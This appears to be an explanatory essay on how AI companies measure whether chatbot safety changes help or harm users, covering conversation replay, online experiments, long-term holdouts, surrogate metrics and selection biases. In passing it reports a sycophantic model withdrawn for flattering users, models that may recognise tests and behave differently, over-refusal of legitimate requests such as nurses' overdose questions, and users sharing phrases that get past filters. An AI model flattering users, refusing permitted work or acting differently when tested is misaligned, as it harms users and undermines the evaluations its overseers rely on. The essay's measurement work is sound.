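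A company could improve on this by replaying the same conversations with the old model as well. Any fault in the replay software that affects both models equally would then cancel out of the comparison. The company could also replay only the conversations that matter most. An experiment would need about 67 million users to include 100,000 people who discuss suicidal plans in one week. A company with enough past conversations on the subject could replay 100,000 of them before anyone had used the new model. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling risky conversations to measure very rare failures, then correcting for the oversampling. Their random samples would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

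Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. In 64% of comparisons between two models, this correctly identified which would misbehave more in live use. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator without access to a company's logs could get a rough idea of which failures were common, but could not verify a claim of "no increase".

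Replaying becomes harder when the chatbot uses tools, because search results and files may have changed since the original conversation. To replay records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. When they gave that model the original conversation, the matching code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. OpenAI included a forecast for its staff's use of Codex in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra.

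Replaying can't show how users would respond to the new model. If the new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, stay longer or come back more often, and so have more dangerous conversations in total. If it refuses too readily, they may rephrase the request or leave. A replay of HH, the sycophantic model OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could have exposed its flattering replies, but not how reading them every day for a month would affect users.

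In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is mildly reassuring for the misbehaviour they tracked, much of which a grader can recognise from a single reply, but less so for emotional reliance, which develops over many conversations.

Their data also show why random assignment remains valuable after launch. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the models. A company that compared the month before a launch with the month after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

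### Which result should win when they disagree?

The case for trusting the online experiment is that it measures what the company ultimately cares about, with real people, the full set of safeguards, and each kind of conversation in its true proportion. The poor record of the hard prompts is also a reason not to assume that every offline regression is real. Models may even behave differently when they recognise a test. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, a grader identified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. However, those evaluations covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, so conversations with simulated users in distress may be harder to recognise as tests.

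The main argument for trusting the offline result is that an online experiment with low statistical power can easily miss an increase in harm. In March and August 2026, OpenAI's offline evaluations found that the new model did worse on self-harm, while its online experiments failed to find an increase, which is weaker evidence. Suppose that, after seeing the offline result, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model makes self-harm responses 20% worse in live use. It then runs an experiment with an 11% chance of detecting such a rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the experiment finds no increase, the probability of a rise falls only from 50% to 48% (0.89 / (0.89 + 0.95)). With 80% power, the same finding would lower it to 17%.

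Offline tests also focus on the conversations where people are most likely to be seriously harmed. If a new version did worse in these conversations, many small improvements elsewhere could hide that in the online average.

A company should therefore treat an offline regression on a severe harm as real unless the online experiment can rule out a meaningful increase in that harm in the same kind of conversation. If the company sets the regression aside, it should publish the upper bound on the increase that justifies doing so. When the online experiment clearly shows an improvement, as it did for GPT-5.1 Thinking on emotional reliance, the company has good reason to believe that the new version is better for most users, but it still has to decide whether the failures in the hard cases are acceptable.

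Companies can settle some disagreements between simulations and online tests without running a larger experiment. In August, OpenAI could have rerun its self-harm simulations with its production safeguards on. If the share of replies that broke policy had fallen from 9.9% to about 3%, the safeguards would have explained why the company saw no increase online. If it had stayed near 9.9%, the online test's lack of statistical power would have been the more likely explanation. Replaying past self-harm conversations through both models would then have helped show whether real users were likely to encounter the same problem.

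## Do early results last, and what does a long-term holdout add?

Most online experiments end within weeks, but a safety change may stay in place for years, and people's reactions to it can fade, grow or reverse in that time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets out what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop. It cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

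### How users' reactions change

A novelty effect is a response to a change that fades as users get used to it. Some people may stop and think the first time a chatbot suggests taking a break, but by the twentieth time they may dismiss the reminder without reading it. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a similar case in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a one-time prompt encouraged people to add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Over a four-week test, the prompt raised clicks on the listed sites by 2.07%. But the gain came from the visit in which people saw the prompt, and the analysts found no significant effect on later visits.

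Resistance to a change can fade in the same way. If a chatbot starts refusing requests in a new style, users may find the style preachy and chat less for a week or two, then stop noticing it.

User learning is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience with the product. Someone who gets warm, validating replies every evening may come to depend on them over several weeks. People who misuse the chatbot and are blocked by a new filter may rephrase their requests until one gets through.

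Users also learn what not to ask a chatbot. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on experiments with language models, points out that an experiment may not reveal a model's improvement at tasks users have learned to avoid until they try those tasks again. For example, if a chatbot stops refusing nurses' questions about overdoses, a two-week test could miss much of the benefit because many nurses gave up asking long ago. It could also miss some of the harm, because people who would misuse the answers gave up too.

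New users have no such habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that people who varied their early requests more went on to use the chatbot for longer. This is only a correlation, but if early experience shapes later use, a restriction could affect new users differently from the established users who make up most of a short test.

### What a two-week test would measure

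Suppose a restriction permanently cuts use by 1% and also causes annoyance that cuts it by a further 4% at first. The annoyance decays with a time constant of 14 days, which means that it falls to 37% of its size every two weeks. The effect on use t days after the change is

effect(t) = −1% − 4% × e^(−t/14)

and the average effect over a test of T days is

−1% − 4% × (14/T) × (1 − e^(−T/14))

For a two-week test, this comes to −3.5%, more than three times the lasting cost.

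Now suppose a warmer model makes more people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The share of dependent users eventually rises by 20%, but the effect builds up with a time constant of eight weeks:

effect(t) = 20% × (1 − e^(−t/56))

Averaged over two weeks, the measured rise is only 2.3%.

| Length of test | Measured fall in use | Measured rise in dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.5% | 2.3% |
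| 4 weeks | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 13 weeks | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1.3% | 14.1% |
| Lasting effect | 1.0% | 20.0% |

If the company allowed use to fall by at most 2% and dependence to rise by at most 5%, a two-week test would lead it to reject the restriction and accept the warmer model. Both decisions would be wrong and would leave users with the less safe version.

Early harm is also harder to detect. If 0.15% of users are dependent in a given week, the 226,000 users per group calculated earlier are enough to detect a 20% rise, but detecting a 2.3% rise takes about 16 million.

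When misusers adapt, a short test instead overstates a filter's long-term benefit. If a filter stops 80% of misuse on its first day but only 30% in the long run, with a time constant of four weeks, a two-week test will show it stopping an average of 69%. A test on 1% of traffic might also understate how quickly misusers adapt, because few of them would be looking for a way around the filter. After a full launch, many more would look, and one of them could post a phrase that gets past the filter for others to use.

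### Checking whether an effect is still changing

The simplest way to check whether an early effect lasts is to plot it by the number of days since each user first encountered the change. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, did this for experiments at Microsoft and describe how the plot can mislead. Only frequent users build up many days of exposure, so the later points come mostly from them. If they react differently from other users, the effect will seem to change over time even if nobody's reaction has changed.

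They recommend following the same people and comparing how much each group has changed:

learning = (treatment late − treatment early) − (control late − control early)

Suppose the treatment group sends 20 messages a week at the start and 21 a month later, while the control group goes from 22 to 21.5. The gap between the groups shrinks by 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 messages a week, which is three-quarters of the initial gap of 2.

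The control group matters because chatbot use often changes without any change to the product. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) found that engagement fell naturally during a seven-week trial of chatbots for nutrition advice. A company that looked only at its treatment group could mistake such a decline for growing annoyance with the safety change.

An early effect can fade quickly. Microsoft tested showing people a page announcing an app's new features, instead of the regular page, when they first opened the updated app. Views of the regular page fell by 5.07% in the first three days, but by the third week the drop was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Each group had about 300,000 users.

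With this method, a seasonal change can look like user learning. For example, if a restriction bothers students most during exams, its effect will shrink when exams end, even if no one has got used to it.

Some companies discard the first few days of data. In the example above, using only the second week would reduce the measured fall in use from 3.5% to 2.9%, still far from 1%. *When Both Sides Adapt* adds that whether to do this depends on what the company wants to know. Discarding early data can help it estimate the long-run effect, but makes comparing two models on the same prompts harder, because users' first messages are alike in both groups and their later ones depend on the replies they have received.

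### How Google measured user learning

People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's search advertising team called ads blindness, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why the team could not measure these changes just by running an ordinary experiment for longer. Showing more ads immediately affects clicks, and the size of that effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations could hide the slower change in users' habits.

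The first solution was a post-period, in which both groups get the same version after the experiment ends. Since both groups now see the same ads, any remaining difference between them must come from what they experienced earlier. But the team has to wait until the end of the experiment, often several months, for an answer.

To track learning over time, the team added a second treatment group and drew new people for it every day from a large pool who normally saw the old version. Each day, both treatment groups saw the same ads, but one had been seeing them for weeks and the other was new to them. The difference in their behaviour was the effect of learning so far. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a similar design in which groups switch to the new version one after another and stay on it.

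Staggered groups need many users, because each comparison uses only part of the sample. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) combines all the comparisons and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations, this made the confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method.

Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along a curve much like those in the decay example. The main cause was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked earlier. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured this quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to.

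The team used these studies, most of which lasted about three months, to build a model that predicts learning from short-term measures. Google could then judge new launches by a metric that included long-term effects. In 2011 it also changed its ad auction to put more weight on users' satisfaction after they clicked. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this benefited both users and the business.

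Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed in its antitrust case against Google describe a set of changes, called Melting Pot, that sharply reduced the number of ads. The rate at which searches earned money fell a lot at first and took several weeks to recover, and total revenue took several months. If Google had judged the changes on revenue in a two-week test, it would have rejected them.

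A chatbot company could use a post-period to test whether a model has a lasting effect on people. It might give a random group a warmer model for three months, then give everyone the same model and survey both groups. If the first group were still more dependent, switching models would not have undone the harm. Picking a new random group every day would work less well for a chatbot, because people would see its personality change for a day and then change back. The company could avoid this by moving another group to the new version each week and keeping it there.

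### What a long-term holdout can measure

A long-term holdout is a small random control group that stays on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. In one of the longest, Facebook showed no ads to a random 0.5% of users for nine years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) studied this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

On a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, a 0.5% holdout would contain 500,000 people. If a harm affected 0.15% of them in a week, one week's data would be enough to detect a 9% difference in that rate between the holdout and everyone else with 80% power. For a harm affecting 0.01%, the smallest detectable difference would be about 35%. More weeks of data would make smaller differences detectable in both cases.

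A company can withhold a single change, such as a break reminder, from some users to measure its effect over six months. It can also keep a cumulative holdout, a group of users who receive none of the changes launched during a period, to measure the combined effect of those changes.

Cumulative holdouts are especially useful for finding small losses that add up. Suppose ten launches in a year each raise the share of dependent users by 2%. A test would need about 21 million users per group to detect the rise from one launch. Together the launches raise the share by 22%, which the 0.5% holdout could easily detect. The holdout would not show which launches were responsible, so the company would need to run separate holdouts for the most suspicious ones or test removing them.

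The holdout's length should depend on how quickly the effect is likely to develop. With the eight-week time constant in the dependence example, the effect reaches 80% of its final size after 13 weeks and 96% after 26. If the company suspects that kind of harm, six months would be a sensible minimum. At the end, the company could move the holdout to the current version and use the following weeks as a post-period.

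### Results from long experiments

Sigerson and colleagues collected published results from long experiments, including these:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after 1 month | Overall activity lower after 2 years |
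| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time up after 3 months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| Pandora changed how many ads it played | Effects measured at 2 months | Some effects more than twice as large after a year |

Such reversals are unusual. Workshop participants thought that the published literature overstates how common they are because they are more interesting to write about. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which analyses those experiments, argues that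 being able to run more tests outweighs the lost reliability.

That is a strong case for short tests of ordinary features, but it applies less well to safety changes. The workshop found reversals more common in three areas. One was changes to content quality, where a company gives up some immediate appeal for something users value later, as many safety changes do. Facebook's experiment is the closest parallel, because the company removed protections against things like clickbait. Users were more active after a month and became less active only much later.

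These studies also measured how much people used a product, not whether it harmed them. Dependence could keep growing while use stayed high. Two months may be long enough to judge a recommendation feature, but not a harm that takes half a year to develop.

No AI company appears to have published results from a months-long holdout on a consumer chatbot. The published experiments are much shorter. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live test of a chatbot with about 6,700 users per group. The new version raised next-day return by 2.15 percentage points and left total active time unchanged. But the study tracked return visits only up to day 7, so it can't show whether the gain lasted.

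The OpenAI and MIT trial lasted a month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) ran for three weeks, with a follow-up survey four weeks later. Of 183 participants, 155 completed the study and 133 of those answered the follow-up. The follow-up was a good idea, but a sample this small could detect only large effects.

Randomised comparisons of AI products can run for months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed more than 6,000 workers and compared a randomly chosen group who were given Microsoft's Copilot assistant with the rest, who were not. The study logged activities such as reading email but did not see the content of anyone's work. A holdout for a safety change would also need to sample and grade conversations.

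### Where holdouts go wrong

A holdout can develop problems over the following months even if users were randomly assigned to it. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn about unstable identifiers, biases in who remains, and false trends.

People may not stay in their assigned group. Someone in a chatbot holdout might open a second account, use the product without logging in, or borrow a partner's phone. They would then usually get the new version, because almost everyone else is on it. If members of the holdout have 30% of their conversations on the new version, a true 20% difference in dependence would measure as about 13%. A safety change can itself cause switching, for example if a teenager who runs into age limits opens an account with a false birth date. Assigning people by login rather than by device helps, but people can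 still open new accounts.

Differential dropout occurs when a change affects who keeps using the product. Simionato and colleagues simulated an advertising change that raised clicks at first. After users got used to it, clicks per active user were almost the same as in the control group. That metric didn't show that users were leaving faster and that the total value of the service to the company had fallen. They recommend multiplying the average outcome per active user by the share of users who remain, then adding up the result over time.

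For a harm metric, this correction isn't enough. Suppose 1% of users are at high risk and 10% of them receive an undesired response each week. A new version produces undesired responses at the same rate for the high-risk users who stay, but its refusals drive half of them away. The share of users who receive an undesired response falls from 0.10% to 0.05%, whether the company counts everyone originally assigned or only those still active. Counting people who leave as zero makes sense for clicks, but not for harm, because they may be getting worse replies elsewhere. The company should check separately whether people who were at risk before the experiment are leaving faster in one group than in the other, and try to survey those who have left.

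Keeping the old version running is harder for a chatbot than for a website layout. The company has to reserve computing capacity for the old model, keep it working with new features, and fix its security flaws. The old model's knowledge also goes out of date. After a year, people in the holdout might be leaving because the chatbot doesn't know about recent events, which would make the new version's safety behaviour look better at retaining users than it is.

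Filters and break reminders are easier to withhold, since the company can switch them off for a small group while everyone uses the same model. But if the company already has good evidence that a safeguard works, leaving people without it for months is hard to justify ethically.

The new version also changes during the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments end up testing a series of updates rather than a single change. If a company launches a warmer model in January, adds memory in March and tightens its self-harm filter in May, a comparison with the holdout in June will measure the combined effect of all three. The filter might hide harm caused by the warmer model. Starting a separate holdout at each major launch would help, as long as its members still receive the later updates.

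### Predicting long-term effects from short-term measures

A company that can't wait six months may try to predict the long-term result. A surrogate is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a widely used way to combine several of them, called a surrogate index. The method has three steps:

1. Using past data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term measures.
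2. In the new experiment, use each person's short-term measures to predict their long-term outcome.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the method's two main assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, so once those are known, knowing who was in the treatment or control group adds no information about the outcome. Comparability means that the relationship between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome is the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

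A safety change can easily break both. Suppose a company's past data show that people's scores on a dependence questionnaire after six months follow the formula

score = 1 + 0.02 × minutes of use per day in the first two weeks

A new version cuts use from 15 minutes a day to 10, so the dependence score predicted from the surrogate falls from 1.3 to 1.2. But the new version is also more flattering, and each minute now has twice the effect, so the true score rises to 1 + 0.04 × 10, or 1.4.

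*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a related failure, the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. This can happen even when the whole effect passes through the short-term measures, if another factor affects both them and the long-term outcome. For a chatbot, that factor could be loneliness. If lonely people chat more and also become more dependent, past data will link chat time to dependence, but cutting their chat time may do nothing about the loneliness.

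The risk grows when a company tries to improve the surrogate directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, then sends notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts what people will do later. A break reminder could similarly reduce minutes of use without making anyone less attached to the chatbot. A new model also keeps affecting people after the two weeks of measurement, so some of its long-term effect can't have passed through what the company measured in that time.

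The evidence on how well surrogates work is mixed. Participants from two organisations said that their surrogate indices agreed closely with long-term experimental results. But in a 21-month experiment on ads at Pandora, estimates from observational data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. Confidence intervals for surrogate index estimates also tend to be too narrow, because they don't account for the assumptions possibly being wrong.

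The workshop therefore preferred surrogates learned from past long experiments, where random assignment removes much of this confounding. Few companies have run enough long experiments, because fitting the model takes at least as many experiments as there are short-term measures in it. Even Google had very few data points, and its model worked for changes to the number and quality of ads but not for changes to page design. A chatbot company with only a few holdouts would have even less reason to trust a model trained on, say, filter changes to predict the effects of a warmer personality.

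A surrogate can still give an early warning. If, after two weeks, people in the treatment group are having longer late-night conversations or more often say they would struggle without the chatbot, the company has good reason to delay the launch or start a larger holdout. Even if these measures look normal, the company needs the holdout for any change that could plausibly cause harm that develops slowly.

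## Whose behaviour do the data represent?

Even a six-month holdout measures only the people and conversations that enter the data. If these differ from the ones a safety decision concerns, there is a selection effect. When selection happens before random assignment, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it may not apply to the people the decision concerns. When it happens afterwards, the groups may no longer be alike, because the safety change itself can influence who gets counted.

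### Heavy users enter the test first

Most experiments count people from their first visit during the test, so frequent users tend to enter sooner. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users. Half are heavy users who visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, about two-thirds of them heavy users.

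Running the test for longer reduces the bias slowly, because the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the test's length. A two-week test would include almost everyone who visits every other day, but only about 38% of people who visit about once a month.

The people a short test misses matter for safety, since some may open a chatbot only when something has gone badly wrong. The test could therefore understate the benefit of a crisis safeguard. It would overstate the average effect of a change that mainly affects heavy users, such as a break reminder.

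Wang and colleagues correct the bias with a method called the jackknife. Analysts estimate the effect from all k days, then estimate it again k times, leaving out a different day each time. The difference shows how quickly the estimate is changing with the length of the test, and therefore how much bias remains:

corrected estimate = k × (estimate from all k days) − (k − 1) × (average estimate with one day left out)

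Suppose a 14-day test finds that a filter causes 30 extra false refusals a day per 1,000 users, and the average with one day left out is 30.15. The corrected estimate is 14 × 30 − 13 × 30.15, or about 28. In simulated 14-day tests, the correction reduced the average error from about 7% to under 1%. When the simulations included a novelty effect, it reduced the error from 11% to 4%.

The method assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit. According to Wang and colleagues, this holds for most product experiments, but a restriction may well make people visit less often. The company should compare the average number of active days in the two groups before it relies on the correction.

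Heavy users also count for more in any average taken over conversations, however long the test runs. Suppose 10 of every 100 users have 20 conversations a week and the other 90 have one each. The 10 heavy users produce 69% of the conversations. If a new model cuts the rate of undesired responses from 1% to 0.5% for them but raises it to 1.5% for everyone else, the rate per conversation falls to 0.81%, even though the model is worse for 90% of users. Averaging each user's own rate instead gives 1.4%, which shows the increase.

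### Who gives feedback?

Users rate very few conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding chatbot inside Google for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations contained such a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a "love" reaction, a heart emoji. An earlier research chatbot from Meta got far more feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found that 31% of that chatbot's users gave thumbs ratings, and that 19% of conversations contained one.

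The people who respond may be unusual too. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, though this may partly reflect where the researchers recruited, which included online forums popular with active ChatGPT users. People also tend to leave ratings when an experience was very good or very bad. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY tasks, and found that its ratings clustered at 1 and 5.

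For safety decisions, the main bias is against refusals. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict love reactions and found that it sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data helped only slightly. In a live test, the chatbot trained most heavily on these predictions received 28% more love reactions, but its safety and helpfulness scores had fallen in offline tests.

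Thumbs-down ratings don't make up for this, because few of them concern safety. Users of Meta's research chatbot gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of replies, mostly for being nonsensical or off topic. Only 0.1% of replies got one for being inappropriate.

The stricter self-harm filter described earlier shows how much this could distort a decision. Per million conversations, it stopped 200 more bad replies and added 800 false refusals. If users press thumbs-down after 5% of false refusals but only 0.5% of bad replies, the filter would add 40 thumbs-down ratings and remove one. The ratings would then suggest that it added 40 false refusals for each bad reply it stopped, when it actually added four.

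Analysts can include more users by inferring satisfaction from the tone of the user's next message. At Google, this covered about 67% of conversations. It can't cover conversations with only one user message, including those where the user gets a refusal and leaves immediately.

A better correction is to ask a random sample of users for a rating and have reviewers grade a random sample of conversations, including unrated ones. The ratings and the grades measure different things. In the study of the recipe and DIY assistant, trained reviewers agreed with each other 80% of the time about whether a conversation was good or bad, but with the users only 61% of the time.

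### Volunteers for early versions

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would sometimes let users opt in to test a model before launch. Volunteers can find faults that staff have missed, but their average experience may not represent everyone else's. They are often enthusiasts who know how to rephrase a refused request, and a trial with such users will understate how much false refusals hinder others. Other volunteers join to see what they can make the model do, which raises measured harm. On Meta's research chatbot, researchers classed 26% of conversations as adversarial because more than 5% of the messages had been flagged.

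Early users of a finished product can be just as unrepresentative. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 37% of users with classifiable names had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52% did by July 2025.

If a company randomly assigns volunteers to the old and new versions, it gets a fair estimate of the effect on volunteers. It can then reweight the result to match its whole user base. Suppose a restriction reduces the weekly return rate by 0.5 percentage points among programmers and 3 points among everyone else. If 80% of the volunteers are programmers, the average fall in the trial will be 1 point. If only 20% of all users are programmers, the reweighted fall is 2.5 points.

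Reweighting corrects only for differences that the company has measured. If people in crisis rarely volunteer and the company can't tell which of its users are in crisis, no weighting will fix the estimate. The company still needs to test the change on a random sample of all users before a full launch.

### Missing conversations and hidden ages

OpenAI regularly publishes statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals. According to *Download data and methodology*, these exclude enterprise messages, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, users who say they are under 18, and users who opted out of having their messages used for training. *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that the figures probably under-represent business and technical use.

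Workplace data also have gaps. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, leaves out educational institutions and data covered by Microsoft's EU Data Boundary.

These exclusions protect privacy, and a company's own safety team may have access to more. But if a company used data with the same gaps to judge a safety change, each gap would bias the decision:

| Missing from the data | Likely bias |
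|---|---|
| Business accounts | A stricter filter looks less costly, because nobody counts false refusals at work |
| Banned accounts | A looser filter looks safer, because many of the likeliest misusers are missing |
| Deleted chats and users who opted out | Harm in private conversations looks rarer |

Some evidence supports the last of these. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found privacy concerns in 3.5% of the Reddit forum's posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, compared with 1.6% of all posts. If those users are also more likely to opt out or delete their chats, the remaining logs will contain too few of these conversations, which are the ones that matter most.

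Even a small group of users missing from the data can distort the measured rate of undesired responses. Suppose 10% of users are missing and undesired responses are ten times as common among them as among visible users. If the rate among visible users is 0.01%, the true overall rate is 0.019%, almost twice as high.

The company can't know the rate among missing users, but it can report how many are missing and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about them. In an experiment, it should also compare how often people in each group delete conversations. If a warmer model leads people to confide more and then delete those conversations, the remaining logs will make the model look better than it is.

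Misclassified ages cause a different problem, because the data include the person but put them in the wrong group. A 15-year-old who gives a false birth date counts as an adult in the Signals data. OpenAI's methodology page gives no estimate of how often this happens.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and the company's age checks identify 70,000 of those. The remaining 30,000 make up 3.2% of the users it treats as adults. If looser rules on adult content harm 1% of these unidentified minors and no actual adults, the measured rate of harm among users treated as adults is 0.03%. The change would probably pass a guardrail metric with a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

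The company could estimate the error by running its age checks on a sample of people whose ages it has verified. It could also report results separately for users whose age is uncertain. Adults misclassified as minors need attention too, because the chatbot will wrongly refuse some of their requests and the company may record those refusals as correct.

### When unhappy users leave

A restriction can improve a chatbot's average rating without making anyone better off. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users rate a chatbot 4 out of 5 and the other 20 rate it 1, for a mean of 3.94. If a restriction drives away those 20 users and changes nobody else's opinion, the mean rises to 4.00.

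Ratings can differ enough between groups of users that a change in who uses an assistant shifts its average rating. In the study of the recipe and DIY assistant, people who completed a task rated it 4.17 on average, while those who never started one rated it 3.05. Any change that discouraged the second group from using the assistant would raise its average rating.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but if analysts then drop people because of something that happened during the test, they may drop different kinds of people from each group. The remedy is to analyse everyone the company assigned to each version, whether or not they stayed, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis.

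We don't know what the 20 leavers now think, but keeping them in the analysis shows that the treatment group's mean rating lies between 3.94, if all 20 would give a 1, and 4.02, if all would give a 5. The company therefore has no evidence of an improvement unless it can contact them.

Excluding some users can be reasonable in one study but make another misleading. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. The analysis left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, which is reasonable for studying how use develops. But in an experiment on an age check at sign-up, the same rule would remove the people whom the check had deterred.

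The head count described earlier can reveal missing people. With an even split, analysts can calculate

z = (n_C − n_T) / √(n_C + n_T)

where n_C and n_T are the numbers of people counted in the control and treatment groups. If nothing is wrong, z will rarely be above 4 or below −4. Repeating the check at each stage helps locate the fault:

| Stage | Control | Treatment | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a group | 100,040 | 99,960 | 0.2 |
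| Opened the app | 80,100 | 79,950 | 0.4 |
| Has a logged conversation | 79,900 | 78,200 | 4.3 |

In this made-up test, the assignment worked, but the two groups lost users at different rates between opening the app and logging a conversation. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 50,000 experiments. The new filter might be timing out, as in the earlier example, or a warning screen might be discouraging people from continuing. A timeout would be a bug and the warning screen's effect would be a real result, but in both cases a simple comparison of the remaining users would be unreliable.

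The check can miss small losses. In the rating example, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 1,000 to 980 in about two-thirds of experiments. Equal numbers also don't guarantee that the groups are alike. A new version might drive away 500 people in distress while persuading 500 programmers to stay.

### Complaints about GPT-5

Complaints and usage data can give very different impressions of the same change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. They called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

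Dai and colleagues used a language model to label the topics of 137,154 posts from the first three years of r/ChatGPT. In the week after GPT-5's release, 1,332 posts expressed frustration with a model version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o, or complained about missing conversations. Of these, 164 also concerned therapy or companionship. By examining narrower topics within the complaints, the researchers found another 242 that involved emotional engagement, such as grief over a lost conversation. By their count, emotional engagement featured in at least 406 of the complaints, or 30.5%.

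OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai and colleagues give the figure as 1.8% in one place, but as 1.9% where they quote the study directly.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of complaint posts in a single week and the other is a share of all consumer messages. People also post about what feels new or upsetting, so a loss felt by a few users can dominate a forum while millions of recipe requests go unmentioned. If the figures were comparable, they would imply that emotional use produces complaints at about 23 times the rate of other use.

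Reddit users are unrepresentative as well. They skew young, male, white and educated, whereas by July 2025 just over half of ChatGPT users with classifiable names had typically feminine names. But the median poster on r/ChatGPT posted only once in three years, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters, so a few obsessive posters don't explain the result.

Neither figure measures harm. As with Replika's users, the grief of GPT-4o's users doesn't show whether their attachment was good for them. The usage figure counts messages by topic, not by whether the replies were good, so a request for advice about a wedding speech counts the same as a message from someone who believes the chatbot is their only friend. A company that relied on the usage figure might expect few people to care about GPT-4o's removal, while one that relied on complaints might restore a model that was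 hurting some of the people who complained.

Forum posts are more useful for spotting a trend that deserves investigation. Posts about therapy and emotional attachment began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that tests whether a topic has become more common than in the past. They found that it could have raised an alert about therapy by 29 October 2024, almost six months before OpenAI released HH. But they chose the topic knowing what had happened later, and when they used topic definitions from March 2023, the method raised no alert.

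### People who leave for another chatbot

A company can't see what happens to people who leave for a rival. The rival sees their new conversations but doesn't know why they switched, so neither company can tell whether a restriction prevented harm or moved it to the rival.

There is little direct evidence on this kind of switching. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, draws on posts from many Reddit forums. One of them, CharacterAIrunaways, supplied 174 quotations from 39 posts. Its name suggests that some people leave Character.AI, a popular companion app, but we can't tell from the posts how many do, where they go, or how they fare afterwards.

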